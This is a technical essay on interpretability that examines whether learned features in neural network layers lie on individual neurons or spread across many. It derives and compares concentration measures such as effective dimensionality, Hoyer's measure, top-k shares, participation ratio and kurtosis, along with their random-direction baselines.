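With ReLU neurons and no bias, spreading a feature evenly over n neurons does not weaken the nonlinearity. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so √n · ReLU(x/√n) = ReLU(x) for every n. The same holds for an uneven spread as long as no weight is negative, because the squared weights still add up to 1. A smooth activation function is nearly linear over a small enough range of inputs, whereas ReLU keeps its kink at zero however small the inputs are.

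With ReLU neurons, a penalty on squared weights does not favour the aligned version either. One neuron with an input weight and an output weight of 1 has a total squared weight of 2, and so do n neurons with input and output weights of 1/√n. To reproduce GELU(x) exactly, n GELU neurons need input weights of 1 and output weights of 1/n, which raises the total from 2 to n + 1/n.

Thresholds bring back the factor of √n. If each ReLU neuron switches on only when its input exceeds t, the spread-out feature gives

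√n · ReLU(x/√n − t) = ReLU(x − √n·t).

With a threshold of t = 0.5, an aligned feature takes effect above a strength of 0.5, and one spread over 100 neurons takes effect above a strength of 5. The threshold matters for any feature that is either absent or present in a positive amount. Such a feature is never negative, so a ReLU passes it through unchanged unless there is a threshold or input from another feature.

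Other active features have a similar effect, since they push each neuron a little to one side or the other of the kink in its ReLU. Averaged over many neurons, the kink blurs into a smooth curve about as wide as the typical push. Suppose that each feature uses k of the layer's n neurons equally, and that j other features are active at strength 1 or −1. About jk/n of them reach any given neuron, each with a push of size 1/√k, so the typical total push is √(j/n). The feature itself, at strength x, moves each of its neurons by x/√k. The response to it is therefore nearly linear for strengths below roughly √(jk/n). In a layer of 100 neurons with ten other features active, this limit is 1 if each feature uses 10 neurons and 2 if each uses 40.

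### Positive and negative weights

All of this assumed that the feature's weights are positive. Suppose instead that the weights all have size 1/√n but only a fraction p are positive, and that the neurons are ReLUs without bias. When x is positive, only the pn neurons with positive weights are active, and each contributes x/n to the readout, so the response is px. When x is negative, only the (1 − p)n neurons with negative weights are active, and the response is (1 − p)x.

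The response therefore has slope p above zero and 1 − p below it. If all the weights are positive, the slopes are 1 and 0, which is an ordinary ReLU. If three quarters are positive, the slopes are 0.75 and 0.25. If half are positive, the slopes are equal and the response is x/2, which is linear at every strength. When the weights differ in size, the same slopes apply if p is the positive weights' share of the squared length.

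The response along a balanced direction is linear at any feature strength, with either ReLU or GELU. Both functions satisfy σ(z) − σ(−z) = z, so every pair of neurons with weights of equal size and opposite sign gives a linear result.

A direction with random signs is nearly balanced between positive and negative weights. With 100 neurons, the positive share is typically within about 0.05 of one half, so the two slopes differ by about 0.1 or less. This difference shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of neurons. Cunningham concludes that features which use the nonlinearity should have weights mostly of one sign. This also limits how many useful features a layer can hold, because the great majority of its exponentially many nearly orthogonal directions are close to balanced.

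One-sided directions also tend to overlap. If two features are spread evenly over all the neurons and the gap between their slopes is g, their cosine similarity is on average g². Keeping half of the kink thus means an average overlap of 0.25, and keeping all of it leaves only one possible direction, (1/√n, …, 1/√n). The overlap is smaller if each feature uses fewer neurons. Two all-positive features that each use k neurons chosen at random have an average cosine similarity of k/n, or 0.1 for 10 neurons out of 100. If k is a small fixed fraction of n, the number of such features with small overlaps still grows exponentially with n, though more slowly. So the sign argument restricts the shape of useful features more than their number. It favours one-sided directions confined to part of the layer, which is a form of partial alignment, but it gives no reason to prefer a single neuron.

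### Reading along another direction

The sign argument has a gap, because it assumes that the network reads the result along the direction in which the feature came in. For a ReLU layer without bias,

ReLU(xf) = ½ (x·f + |x|·|f|),

where |f| is f with its minus signs removed. The linear half of the output lies along f and the nonlinear half lies along |f|. When f is balanced, |f| is at right angles to it, so a readout along f misses the nonlinear half entirely. The nonlinear half is still there for another readout to use.

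Four ReLU neurons are enough to show this for the logical AND of two features, A and B, each either absent (0) or present (1).

| Neuron | Weight for A | Weight for B | Activation, A only | Activation, B only | Activation, both | Readout weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | ½ |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −½ |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −½ |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ |

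The layer computes AND exactly, since the readout gives 0 for A alone, 0 for B alone and 1 for both together. It does so even though each feature is perfectly balanced and spread over the whole layer, and the readout is at right angles to both features.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves that this works at scale with random weights. In a wide enough ReLU layer with no bias and weights drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, a linear readout can recover the AND of any pair of inputs to within a small error, as long as few inputs are active at once. Following the rule in the table, the readout adds the neurons on which the two inputs have weights of the same sign and subtracts the others. As Hänni and colleagues point out, a random layer makes these ANDs available without training, so finding one in a language model does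 not show that the model uses it.

Training can produce a similar scheme. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons to provide the AND of every pair of 100 inputs, with three inputs active at a time. Every neuron ended up with weights on all the inputs, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of them and −0.25 for the rest, which average out close to zero. For each pair of inputs, the trained readout again added the neurons whose weights on the two inputs had the same sign and subtracted those whose weights had opposite signs. Even with 4,950 neurons, enough for one per pair, training did not give each AND its own neuron. The scheme depended on sparsity. With about ten or more active inputs, training began to settle on cruder solutions, some of which merely added the two inputs.

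### Interference against the number of directions

Cunningham ran a simulation to see how many features could be active before interference hid the nonlinearity. The layer again had 100 GELU neurons, and each feature was a random direction with k non-zero weights. The simulation varied one feature's strength between −√k and √k, the range the scaling result requires, while a fixed number of other features were active. It measured the output along the varied feature's direction.

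Two regressions predicted this output from the input strength, one with a straight line and one with an added squared term. The measure of nonlinearity was how much the squared term raised R², the share of variance explained, on a held-out fifth of the data. Cunningham counted how many features could be active before this gain fell below 0.1. A separate calculation estimated how many directions the layer could hold by enlarging a random set of features until the average cosine similarity between each feature and its nearest neighbour in the set rose above 0.3.

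As k increased, the layer could hold more nearly orthogonal features, but fewer could be active at once. Two features with equal positive weights that share one neuron have a cosine similarity of 0.5 if each uses two neurons, but only 0.1 if each uses ten, so wider spreads allow more nearly orthogonal features. Fewer can be active at once because the number of active features that reach a given neuron grows in proportion to k, and their contributions move the neuron's input away from the curved part of GELU.

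Spreading also has an advantage that the counts don't capture. A feature aligned with a single neuron can't use the nonlinearity if another, strong feature pushes that neuron far from its bend. When a feature is spread over many neurons, some of them are likely to stay near the bend.

The simulation is better evidence for the trade-off than for any particular number. Cunningham describes both thresholds as arbitrary, and the first is strict. For a feature with equal positive weights and no interference, the squared term raises R² by only about 0.11 over the range used, so a cut-off of 0.1 leaves little room for interference from other features. The count of directions errs on the low side, because a trained network could arrange its features better than chance does. The test also measures nonlinearity only along the feature's own direction, so it would score the four-neuron AND layer as linear.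 Because nothing in the simulation was trained, it shows what spread-out features could do but not whether networks learn them.

### Trained networks that spread their features

A more direct test uses a small network with more functions to compute than neurons. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained 50 ReLU neurons without bias to output the ReLU of each of 100 inputs. Each input was zero 98 per cent of the time. When trained on squared error, the network computed half of the functions perfectly and did not compute the rest. When trained on the fourth power of the error instead, it computed all 100 about equally well, and its loss was roughly 28 times lower than that of a network that computes only half.

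In this second solution, each input had weights of around 0.34 on five to seven neurons and around −0.02 on all the others. Positive weights therefore made up about 97 per cent of each input's squared length, as expected from the sign argument for a network that reads features out along the neurons that encode them. Each neuron was used by 10 to 12 inputs, so an active input interfered with the outputs of others that shared its neurons. The network limited this interference by shrinking every output to about 0.81 of its correct size.

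The loss function determined which of the two solutions training found, because it sets how heavily large errors count. Suppose one solution has errors of 1 and 0 on two functions, and the other has errors of 0.8 on both. The squared errors add up to 1 for the first solution and 1.28 for the second, which favours neglecting one function, while the fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.82, which favours sharing neurons between both. Language models are trained on neither loss, so the experiment shows that gradient descent can find a spread-out nonlinear solution, but not how often it does in practice.

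This toy model's history is also a reason for caution. An earlier version seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons, even under squared error. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) traced this advantage to other inputs being unintentionally mixed into the training targets. The advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing.

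The successful solution resembles a second construction by Hänni and colleagues, in which each neuron reads a random subset of the inputs with weight 1 and has a bias of −1. A neuron switches on when at least two of its inputs are active, and averaging the neurons that read both A and B gives their AND. The weights stay at 1 however many neurons read an input, so each input already has the √n scaling. For a fixed error and a fixed number of active inputs, the required width grows only as the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of inputs, but Shi and colleagues put that power at about 25 billion for a million inputs.

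*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) found a related pattern in small networks trained on logical formulas. The inputs to an AND had positive weights on a shared set of neurons, and each neuron in the set computed the AND independently. As the formulas grew, the networks could no longer fit such sets and their accuracy broke down.

Interference can cause rare, large errors rather than a small, constant one. In *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, Gibson (2026) trained a one-layer ReLU network to spread probability evenly over a given set of tokens, and the network assigned each token its own sparse pattern of neurons. The network was nearly always right, but occasionally the patterns of the given tokens together covered the pattern of a token outside the set, which then received about as much probability as the given ones.

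### How nonlinear language models' layers are

Some measurements of language models appear to support the original objection. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained one sparse autoencoder on the input of an MLP layer and another on its output, using the openly released Pythia language models. A penalty encouraged each output feature to depend on few input features. When they varied one input feature and held the others fixed, the response of an output feature was a straight line in the vast majority of cases. Many of the exceptions stayed at zero up to a threshold and then rose linearly. The penalty accounts for some of this linearity, since autoencoders trained without it gave fewer straight lines.

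A layer can still be nonlinear when its response to each single feature is a straight line. Consider a neuron that computes ReLU(A + B − 1), with A and B between 0 and 1. If B is 1, the output equals A, and if B is 0, the output is always 0. Both responses to A are straight lines, but the neuron computes an AND because B determines which line applies. The features that Farnik and colleagues studied are also directions at the layer's input and output, so the results do not show how those features are spread over the neurons in between.

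In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) replaced whole MLP layers, one at a time, with the linear map that best approximated them. In GPT-2 Large, no replacement raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by more than 3.7 per cent. In the largest Pythia model tested, the increase stayed below 4 per cent for a run of middle layers but reached 513 per cent for the first layer. A small increase may mean that a layer is nearly linear or only that the model depends little on it. Either way, the results are consistent with a spread-out feature passing through a middle layer almost unchanged.

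Balogh also compared the linear map with the real layer on individual tokens. The linear map did about as well on most of them, and the drop in performance was concentrated in a small minority. The identity of a token hardly predicted whether it would be in that minority. Words that needed the nonlinearity in one set of Wikipedia articles often did not need it in another.

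## Effective dimensionality from summed absolute weights

How well a feature can use a layer's nonlinearity depends partly on how many neurons it is spread over. If a direction has equal weights on some neurons and zero on the rest, this number is the count of non-zero weights. But learned directions have weights of many sizes, and almost none are exactly zero, so that count would include nearly every neuron in the layer.

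The effective number of neurons is a count that allows for the sizes of the weights. For a direction w with weights w₁, …, wₙ, it is

N = (Σ|wᵢ|)² / Σwᵢ².

If w has length one, the denominator is 1 and N is the square of the summed absolute weights. For the direction (0.6, 0.8), the absolute weights sum to 1.4, so N is 1.96, slightly below 2 because the two weights are not quite equal. For (0.96, 0.28), which has 92 per cent of its squared length on one neuron, the sum is 1.24 and N is 1.54.

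The direction (0.9, 0.3, 0.2, −0.2, 0.1, 0.1) is spread less evenly over its six neurons. Its squared weights add up to 1 and its absolute weights to 1.8, so N is 3.24, about the same as for an even spread over three neurons. Small weights contribute a lot to N. Setting the two weights of 0.1 to zero removes only 2 per cent of the squared length but lowers N to 2.61. Measures that give small weights less influence can therefore rank directions differently.

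### Bounds, scale and sign

N always lies between 1 and n. For the lower bound, expand the square:

(Σ|wᵢ|)² = Σwᵢ² + Σ |wᵢ||wⱼ|, where the last sum runs over all i ≠ j.

The last sum is never negative, so N is at least 1. The sum is zero only when just one weight is non-zero, so N equals 1 exactly when the direction lies on a single neuron.

The upper bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (Σaᵢbᵢ)² ≤ Σaᵢ² · Σbᵢ². Setting aᵢ = |wᵢ| and bᵢ = 1 gives

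(Σ|wᵢ|)² ≤ n · Σwᵢ²,

and dividing by Σwᵢ² gives N ≤ n. The two sides are equal only when all the weights have the same size. Applying the inequality to the non-zero weights alone shows that N never exceeds their number. For an even spread over k neurons with weights of size c, N is (kc)²/(kc²) = k.

*Estimating Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing* (Lopes, 2012) studied the same quantity under the name "numerical sparsity". Compressed sensing recovers a long vector from a few measurements, and the number of measurements needed depends on how many coordinates matter. Lopes points out that the number of non-zero weights is unstable, because a tiny disturbance can make every zero weight non-zero. The same disturbance changes N only slightly. However, N is usually smaller than the number of non-zero weights. If 100 weights fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, N is about 16. If they fall off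 more slowly, as 1, 1/√2, 1/√3 and so on, N is about 67.

N also limits how well a few neurons can represent the whole direction. In a direction of length one, the absolute values of all the weights sum to √N, while those of the T largest weights sum to at most √T, by the same inequality. If N is 400, the 100 neurons with the largest weights therefore account for at most half of the summed absolute weight.

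Multiplying the whole direction by a constant c multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by c², so N stays the same, although rescaling individual neurons does change it. The denominator also means that N can differ between vectors with the same summed absolute weights. *Low-Latency Activation-Regularized Sparse Neural Operators with Distillation Assistance* (2026) gives the example of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0, 1, 0), whose absolute values both add up to 2. Dividing the squared sum by the sum of squares gives 4 for the first vector and 2 for the second.

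The signs of the weights don't affect N either, because the formula uses only their absolute values and squares. A direction with weights of 0.1 on 100 neurons has an N of 100, and so does one with 50 weights of 0.1 and 50 of −0.1. The balance of positive and negative weights does affect how nonlinearly a ReLU layer responds to a feature. Measuring that balance requires a second number, such as the positive weights' share of the squared length.

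### The score of a random direction

A direction that has nothing to do with the neuron axes does not score n. To see what it does score, draw each weight independently from a standard normal distribution, which makes every direction equally likely. The average absolute value of such a weight is √(2/π), about 0.80, and its average square is 1. In a wide layer, the absolute weights therefore add up to about n√(2/π) and the squares to about n, so

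N ≈ (n√(2/π))² / n = 2n/π ≈ 0.64n.

The exact average effective dimensionality of a random direction is 1 + (n − 1)·2/π, where n is the number of neurons. This is 326 for 512 neurons and 1,304 for 2,048. For two neurons it is 1.64, so the direction (0.6, 0.8), with an effective dimensionality of 1.96, is more evenly spread than a typical random direction.

Individual random directions stay close to the average. The standard deviation of N is about 0.34√n, or 7.7 for 512 neurons, so roughly 95 per cent of random directions in such a layer have an N between 311 and 341. A feature with an N of 300 would clearly be more concentrated than a typical random direction, but only slightly. Comparing 300 with the maximum of 512 would greatly overstate its alignment.

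The factor of 0.64 comes from the variation in the sizes of the weights. If v is the standard deviation of the absolute weights divided by their mean, then

N = n / (1 + v²).

Other distributions of weights therefore have factors of their own:

| Distribution of the weights | N as a fraction of n |
|---|---|
| All the same size | 1 |
| Uniform between −1 and 1 | 0.75 |
| Gaussian | 0.64 |
| Laplace (sharper peak, heavier tails) | 0.50 |

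The same factors apply to a feature that uses only part of a layer. Gaussian weights on 100 neurons and zeros elsewhere give an N of about 64, the same as equal weights on 64 neurons. N is therefore the equivalent number of equally weighted neurons, and the feature usually uses more neurons than that.

### Squared and unsquared versions

Much of the literature uses the ratio without squaring it:

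r = Σ|wᵢ| / √(Σwᵢ²).

The value r is the square root of N and ranges from 1 to √n. The best-known measure based on r is Hoyer's, proposed in 2004, which *Sparse Activity and Sparse Connectivity in Supervised Learning* (2016) gives as (√n − r)/(√n − 1). It is 1 when a direction lies on a single neuron and 0 when its weight is spread evenly across all of them. The table compares the three quantities for unit-length directions in a layer of 512 neurons.

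| Direction | Unsquared ratio r | N | Hoyer's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Even spread over 100 neurons | 10 | 100 | 0.58 |
| Typical random direction | 18.1 | 326 | 0.21 |
| Even spread over all 512 | 22.6 | 512 | 0 |

Only N can be read as a number of neurons. A reader who took the unsquared ratio for a count would conclude that a random direction uses 18 neurons. Hoyer's measure can also mislead, because a feature that uses 100 neurons equally scores 0.58, which sounds fairly concentrated.

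SAS's *Hoyer's sparseness measure* (2026) gives the same unsquared formula. *DeepHoyer* (2019), a paper on sparsity penalties for neural network weights, notes that earlier work on image deblurring and similar problems used r directly as a penalty. The ratio suits this use because, like the number of non-zero weights, it is smallest when the vector lies along an axis. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) reverses Hoyer's scale by using (r − 1)/(√n − 1), so that 0 means a single non-zero value and 1 means an even spread.

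Lopes used the squared version, as did later work on recovering sparse signals. *An efficient proximal algorithm for squared L1 over L2 regularized sparse recovery* (2025) recommends it partly because it can be interpreted as an "effective number of coordinates", but adds that few practical applications had used it. Squaring doesn't change which of two directions in the same layer counts as more concentrated, but it does affect averages, because the square of the average r is generally lower than the average N. If half of a layer's features each lie on one neuron and the other half are each spread evenly over 100, the average N is 50.5, while the average r is 5.5 and its square is about 30.

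### A count or a fraction

Because layers differ in width, we could report either N or N/n. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) offers a way to choose. It tests fifteen measures against six criteria, four of which come from the economics of inequality, with weights in place of incomes. N is not among the fifteen, but we can see how it behaves on the paper's test vector (0, 1, 3, 5).

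| Change to (0, 1, 3, 5) | Required effect on sparsity | N | N/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | | 2.31 | 0.58 |
| Move 1 from the largest weight to a small one: (0, 2, 3, 4) | Lower | 2.79 | 0.70 |
| Double every weight | None | 2.31 | 0.58 |
| Add 0.5 to every weight | Lower | 2.69 | 0.67 |
| Append a second copy of the vector | None | 4.63 | 0.58 |
| Raise the largest weight to 20 | Higher | 1.40 | 0.35 |
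| Append two zeros | Higher | 2.31 | 0.39 |

A lower N means a sparser vector. As a measure of sparsity, N violates two of the criteria because it doubles when the vector is copied and doesn't change when zeros are added. Both behaviours are right for a count of neurons, since a feature copied onto a second set of neurons uses twice as many, and neurons with zero weight contribute nothing to the feature.

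N/n meets all six criteria for any vector, not just this one. Of the fifteen measures that Hurley and Rickard tested, only the Gini index, a standard measure of income inequality, met all six. N/n is therefore better for comparing how concentrated features are in layers of different widths. The value of N/n expected by chance is 0.64. N is more useful for estimating how many neurons a person would have to inspect.

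Hurley and Rickard correctly list Hoyer's measure as meeting the requirement that adding the same amount to every weight should lower sparsity, but they mistakenly list 1/r as failing it. For a fixed number of weights, the two measures always rise and fall together, so they must both pass or both fail. Both pass, because adding a positive constant to positive weights raises their mean without changing their standard deviation, so v falls and N rises.

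### Percentages on Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia, a website with a page for each feature of many sparse autoencoders, has a panel headed "Neuron Alignment". The panel lists three neurons, the feature's weight on each, and that weight as a percentage of the L1 norm. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute weights, so the percentage for neuron i is

pᵢ = |wᵢ| / Σ|wⱼ|.

These percentages are shares of the summed absolute weights, not of squared length. For (0.6, 0.8), they are 43 and 57 per cent, while the shares of squared length are 36 and 64 per cent.

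The full list of percentages would determine N, because dividing the top and bottom of its formula by (Σ|wᵢ|)² gives

N = 1 / Σpᵢ².

For (0.6, 0.8), that is 1/(0.43² + 0.57²), or 1.96 again. The result does not depend on the direction's length. *Unknown sparsity in compressed sensing* (2015) treats this as one member of a family of counts, (Σpᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q)), which *Sparse Recovery* (2024) relates to Rényi entropy, a generalisation of the usual measure of uncertainty. Setting q to 0 counts the non-zero weights, and setting it to 2 gives N. As q grows without limit, the count approaches 1 divided by the largest pᵢ.

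That last count is easy to confuse with N, which can't be lower than the count and is often much higher. For a feature direction whose largest share is 0.7 per cent, the count is 1/0.007, or about 143. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, used a version of it to estimate how many features are active in one activation vector. On artificial data, the estimate closely tracked the true number up to about 20 and then levelled off.

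Feature 28411 in an autoencoder for the first layer of Pythia-70M, a small open language model, has the automatic label "concepts related to multidimensionality". It makes the model more likely to predict word endings such as "imensional". The panel lists weights of 0.13, 0.11 and 0.10, which are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6 per cent of the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute weights). The first weight implies a sum of 0.13/0.007, or about 18.6. For a direction of length one, N is then 18.6², or about 345 out of 512, compared with 326 for a random direction.

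Rounding makes this estimate very imprecise. The first weight could be from 0.125 to 0.135 and its percentage from 0.65 to 0.75, so the sum could be from 16.7 to 20.8 and N from 278 to 431. The third row limits the sum to at most 19.1, which lowers the upper bound on N to 364. A random direction would produce a similar panel, since the largest of its 512 weights would typically be about 0.14, or 0.8 per cent of the sum. But an N of 280, six standard deviations below the random average, would also fit the figures.

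The estimate also depends on the length of the decoder vector, which Neuronpedia does not list. Some autoencoders fix that length at one, but *Aligned Training* (2026) describes another common design, which lets the lengths vary and multiplies each feature's penalty by the length of its decoder vector. For an autoencoder of that kind, the estimate is the squared sum divided by the squared length. If this feature's vector had a length of 1.1, the estimate would fall from 345 to 285.

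Whatever the length, if no neuron has more than 0.75 per cent of the L1 norm, Σpᵢ² is at most 0.0075 and N is at least 133. The 0.75 per cent maximum assumes that the panel ranks weights by absolute value. All three listed weights are positive, so the panel may rank by signed value instead, and an unlisted negative weight could then be larger in absolute value. N can't exceed 512, which rules out a length below about 0.74.

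A more basic problem is that the 512 coordinates are not neurons. The configuration on this autoencoder's Neuronpedia page specifies the output of the MLP layer, although Neuronpedia files the autoencoder under "MLP Post", which suggests activations just after the nonlinearity. The MLP output comes after the down-projection, which mixes the neurons together. Pythia-70M's MLP layers have 2,048 neurons, according to *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, and none of them is a direct input to this autoencoder. No elementwise nonlinearity acts on the 512 output coordinates, so even an N close to 1 would not have shown that the feature lay on a neuron.

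### Use on learned features

It is unclear who first applied N to learned feature directions. Lopes had already noted that vectors with an N near 1 are aligned with the coordinate axes, but was writing about signals in general. In interpretability research, related formulas often measure something else. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, for example, applies its version of Hoyer's measure to one feature's activations across many inputs. A low value means that the feature responds to few inputs, but it may still be spread over every neuron.

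Early studies of sparse autoencoders judged neuron alignment in ways other than summing absolute weights. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* used squared decoder weights and kurtosis. Cunningham's *Some additional SAE thoughts* also did not turn the sum of absolute weights into a measure.

Bricken and colleagues counted the weights above a threshold. For a feature that responds to Arabic script, 27 of 512 neurons had weights of at least 0.1 in absolute value, and the three largest were all negative. A random direction of length one would have about 12 weights that large, so the Arabic feature has more large weights than chance would produce, but it is far from lying on a single neuron. The count depends heavily on the threshold, however. If an even spread widens from 99 neurons to 101, the number of weights above 0.1 falls from 99 to zero, while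 N rises only from 99 to 101.

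## Top-neuron shares, participation ratio and kurtosis

The number of weights above a threshold can fall from 99 to zero when a feature barely changes. We can avoid such jumps by counting the fewest neurons that make up a fixed share of the direction's squared length. For a share of nine tenths, the count is 90 when the direction is spread evenly over 99 neurons and 91 when it is spread evenly over 101.

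For a direction w, let pᵢ = wᵢ² / Σⱼ wⱼ² be neuron i's share of the squared length, which is simply wᵢ² when w has length one. These shares add up to 1. They differ from the percentages on Neuronpedia, which are shares of the summed absolute weights. The top-k share is the sum of the k largest pᵢ. The inverse measure is the smallest number of neurons whose shares together reach a chosen total.

The direction (0.9, 0.3, 0.2, −0.2, 0.1, 0.1) has shares of 81, 9, 4, 4, 1 and 1 per cent, so its top-1 share is 81 per cent and its top-2 share is 90 per cent. Keeping only the largest weight gives the vector (0.9, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), which has 90 per cent of the original length. The number of neurons needed to hold 90 per cent of this feature is therefore one if measured by length and two if measured by squared length.

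The k largest weights form a vector whose length is the square root of the top-k share, which is also the vector's cosine similarity to the full direction. *Compressible Distributions for High-dimensional Statistics* (Gribonval, Cevher and Davies, 2011) uses the length of the part left out, whose square is one minus the top-k share. In the example, the part kept has length 0.9 and the part left out has length 0.44. Squared length is the safer measure because the two squares add up to exactly 1, while the lengths add up to more than 1.

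### Top-k shares of a random direction

*Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* classed a feature as dense if its ten largest weights, out of 2,048, made up less than 35 per cent of its squared length. Whether 35 per cent is high or low depends on the share expected by chance.

In a wide layer, each weight of a random direction is very nearly Gaussian, a fact that *Extremal statistics of quadratic forms of GOE/GUE eigenvectors* (2022) traces to a result of Borel from 1906. O'Rourke, Vu and Wang (2016), in *Eigenvectors of random matrices*, give the top-k share that follows. If k is a fraction δ of the neurons, the share approaches

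δ + √(2/π) · z · exp(−z²/2),

where z is the value that a standard normal number exceeds in absolute size with probability δ. For a quarter of the neurons, z is 1.15 and the share is 72 per cent. Solving the formula for δ gives the number of neurons needed:

| Share of squared length | Share of length | Neurons needed in a random direction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 12% |
| 81% | 90% | 33% |
| 90% | 95% | 44% |
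| 99% | 99.5% | 73% |

Confusing length with squared length would change the baseline for "90 per cent" from 44 per cent of the neurons to 33 per cent. The baselines are stable because the top-k share varies little between random directions in a wide layer. O'Rourke and colleagues proved this, and their simulations with 600 coordinates showed the same.

In a layer of 2,048 neurons, the ten largest weights of a random direction account for about 5 per cent of its squared length, and the largest alone accounts for about 0.6 per cent. Most of that 5 per cent comes from choosing the neurons after seeing the weights, since ten neurons chosen beforehand would account for only 0.5 per cent on average. The 35 per cent cut-off is seven times the 5 per cent chance level, so a feature can count as dense and still be much more concentrated than a random direction.

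Weights with heavier tails than a Gaussian lower the number of neurons needed, though by less than one might expect. Gribonval and colleagues worked out the case of the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and a reputation for producing sparse vectors. The largest fraction κ of the weights holds

κ · (1 + ln(1/κ) + ½ ln²(1/κ))

of the squared length. Half of it then lies on 7 per cent of the neurons, but nine tenths still takes 33 per cent. Gribonval and colleagues conclude that a few coordinates cannot approximate such vectors well. They can do so if the tails are heavy enough to make the variance infinite. In that case any fixed fraction of the neurons, however small, holds nearly all the squared length once the layer is wide enough.

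### The participation ratio

A top-k share depends on the choice of k. The participation ratio needs no such choice:

PR = (Σwᵢ²)² / Σwᵢ⁴ = 1 / Σpᵢ².

The participation ratio equals k when the weight is spread evenly over k neurons, as does N, the effective number of neurons computed from summed absolute weights. If we draw two neurons independently, choosing neuron i with probability pᵢ each time, they match with probability Σpᵢ². The participation ratio is therefore the average number of pairs we must draw to get a match. Martino and Elvira (2026), in *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures*, give this interpretation for importance sampling, a statistical method that uses random samples with unequal weights. There the formula estimates how many equally weighted samples would be worth as much as the weighted ones.

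Physicists use the same ratio to count the basis states that make up a quantum state. *Dipolarly-Coupled Chaotic Quantum Spin Systems* (2017) calls it the "number of principal components" and gives (n + 2)/3 as its average for a random vector with real coordinates. The 3 comes from the fourth moment of a Gaussian, as *Nonequilibrium quantum states emerging from flippable spins in random networks* (2025) explains. Strictly, (n + 2)/3 is the reciprocal of the average of Σwᵢ⁴, but the average participation ratio differs from it by less than one neuron. For 2,048 neurons, the baseline is 683, about half the value of N for the same random directions (1,304).

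The two counts differ because the participation ratio uses fourth powers, which make small weights almost irrelevant. For the six-neuron direction above, the participation ratio is 1.50 and N is 3.24. Setting the two weights of 0.1 to zero lowers the participation ratio by 4 per cent and N by 19 per cent.

N and the participation ratio can move in opposite directions. Hurley and Rickard took the weights (0.3, 1, 2) and moved 0.01 from the second to the first, giving (0.31, 0.99, 2). A transfer from a larger weight to a smaller one should make a vector less sparse, and N does rise, from 2.139 to 2.145, but the participation ratio falls from 1.523 to 1.518. The transfer leaves the sum of absolute weights unchanged but shortens the vector slightly, which raises the largest weight's share of the squared length from 78.6 to 78.8 per cent. Hurley and Rickard consider this a flaw in the reciprocal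 of the participation ratio, which they call kurtosis. The objection does not apply if we transfer squared length instead of weight, because moving some of a larger share pᵢ to a smaller one, without reversing their order, always raises the participation ratio.

### Kurtosis

Kurtosis usually means the average fourth power of a set of numbers, divided by the square of their average second power, after subtracting the mean. If we leave the mean in, the kurtosis of a direction's weights is

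(Σwᵢ⁴ / n) / (Σwᵢ² / n)² = n · Σwᵢ⁴ / (Σwᵢ²)² = n / PR.

Kurtosis about zero is therefore n, the number of neurons in the layer, divided by the participation ratio. It is 1 for a feature spread evenly over the whole layer, about 3 for a random direction and n for a feature on a single neuron. The highest excess kurtosis in the replication on 2,048 neurons was about 1,700. Adding 3 to get the full kurtosis, then dividing 2,048 by it, gives a participation ratio of about 1.2, so that feature lay almost entirely on one neuron.

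Subtracting the mean changes kurtosis little when positive and negative weights roughly balance, or when a feature uses few neurons. It matters for a broad feature whose weights have the same sign. Suppose a feature has equal positive weights on 90 per cent of a layer's neurons and zeros on the rest. Its kurtosis about zero is 1.1, which correctly indicates a very even spread. Its kurtosis about the mean is 8.1 because the unused neurons are now the outliers, so the high value does not indicate that the feature is concentrated in a few neurons.

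Average kurtosis can also mislead, because a few very concentrated features can dominate it. Halving the number of neurons a feature uses doubles its kurtosis, so going from 2,048 neurons to 1,024 adds 1, while going from two neurons to one adds 1,024. Similarly, when Hurley and Rickard filled vectors with a growing proportion of zeros, their version of kurtosis hardly rose until the vectors were already very sparse. If 99 features in a layer of 2,048 neurons have a kurtosis of 3 and one has a kurtosis of 2,048, the average is about 23. A feature with that kurtosis would have a participation ratio near 87, but 99 of these 100 features are no more concentrated than random directions.

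### Why 3 is the value to compare with

In their work on the residual stream, Elhage and colleagues explain why we should expect a kurtosis of 3 if the axes have no special role. If nothing ties a feature to the axes, its direction is effectively random. A random direction is a list of independent Gaussian numbers multiplied by a common factor, which does not affect kurtosis, so the weights should have the kurtosis of a Gaussian distribution. The numbers must be Gaussian because independent draws from most other distributions favour some directions over others. Elhage and colleagues applied the argument to whole activation vectors, which also relies on the fact that a sum of scaled Gaussian lists is Gaussian.

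With 2,048 neurons, the kurtosis of random directions varies around 3 with a standard deviation of about 0.11, so roughly 95 per cent of them have a kurtosis between 2.8 and 3.2. A feature with a kurtosis of 4 is nine standard deviations above the baseline, too far to be plausibly explained by chance. But its participation ratio is 512, only a quarter below the random value of 683. Kurtosis can therefore give overwhelming evidence that a feature's direction depends on the axes even when the feature uses hundreds of neurons.

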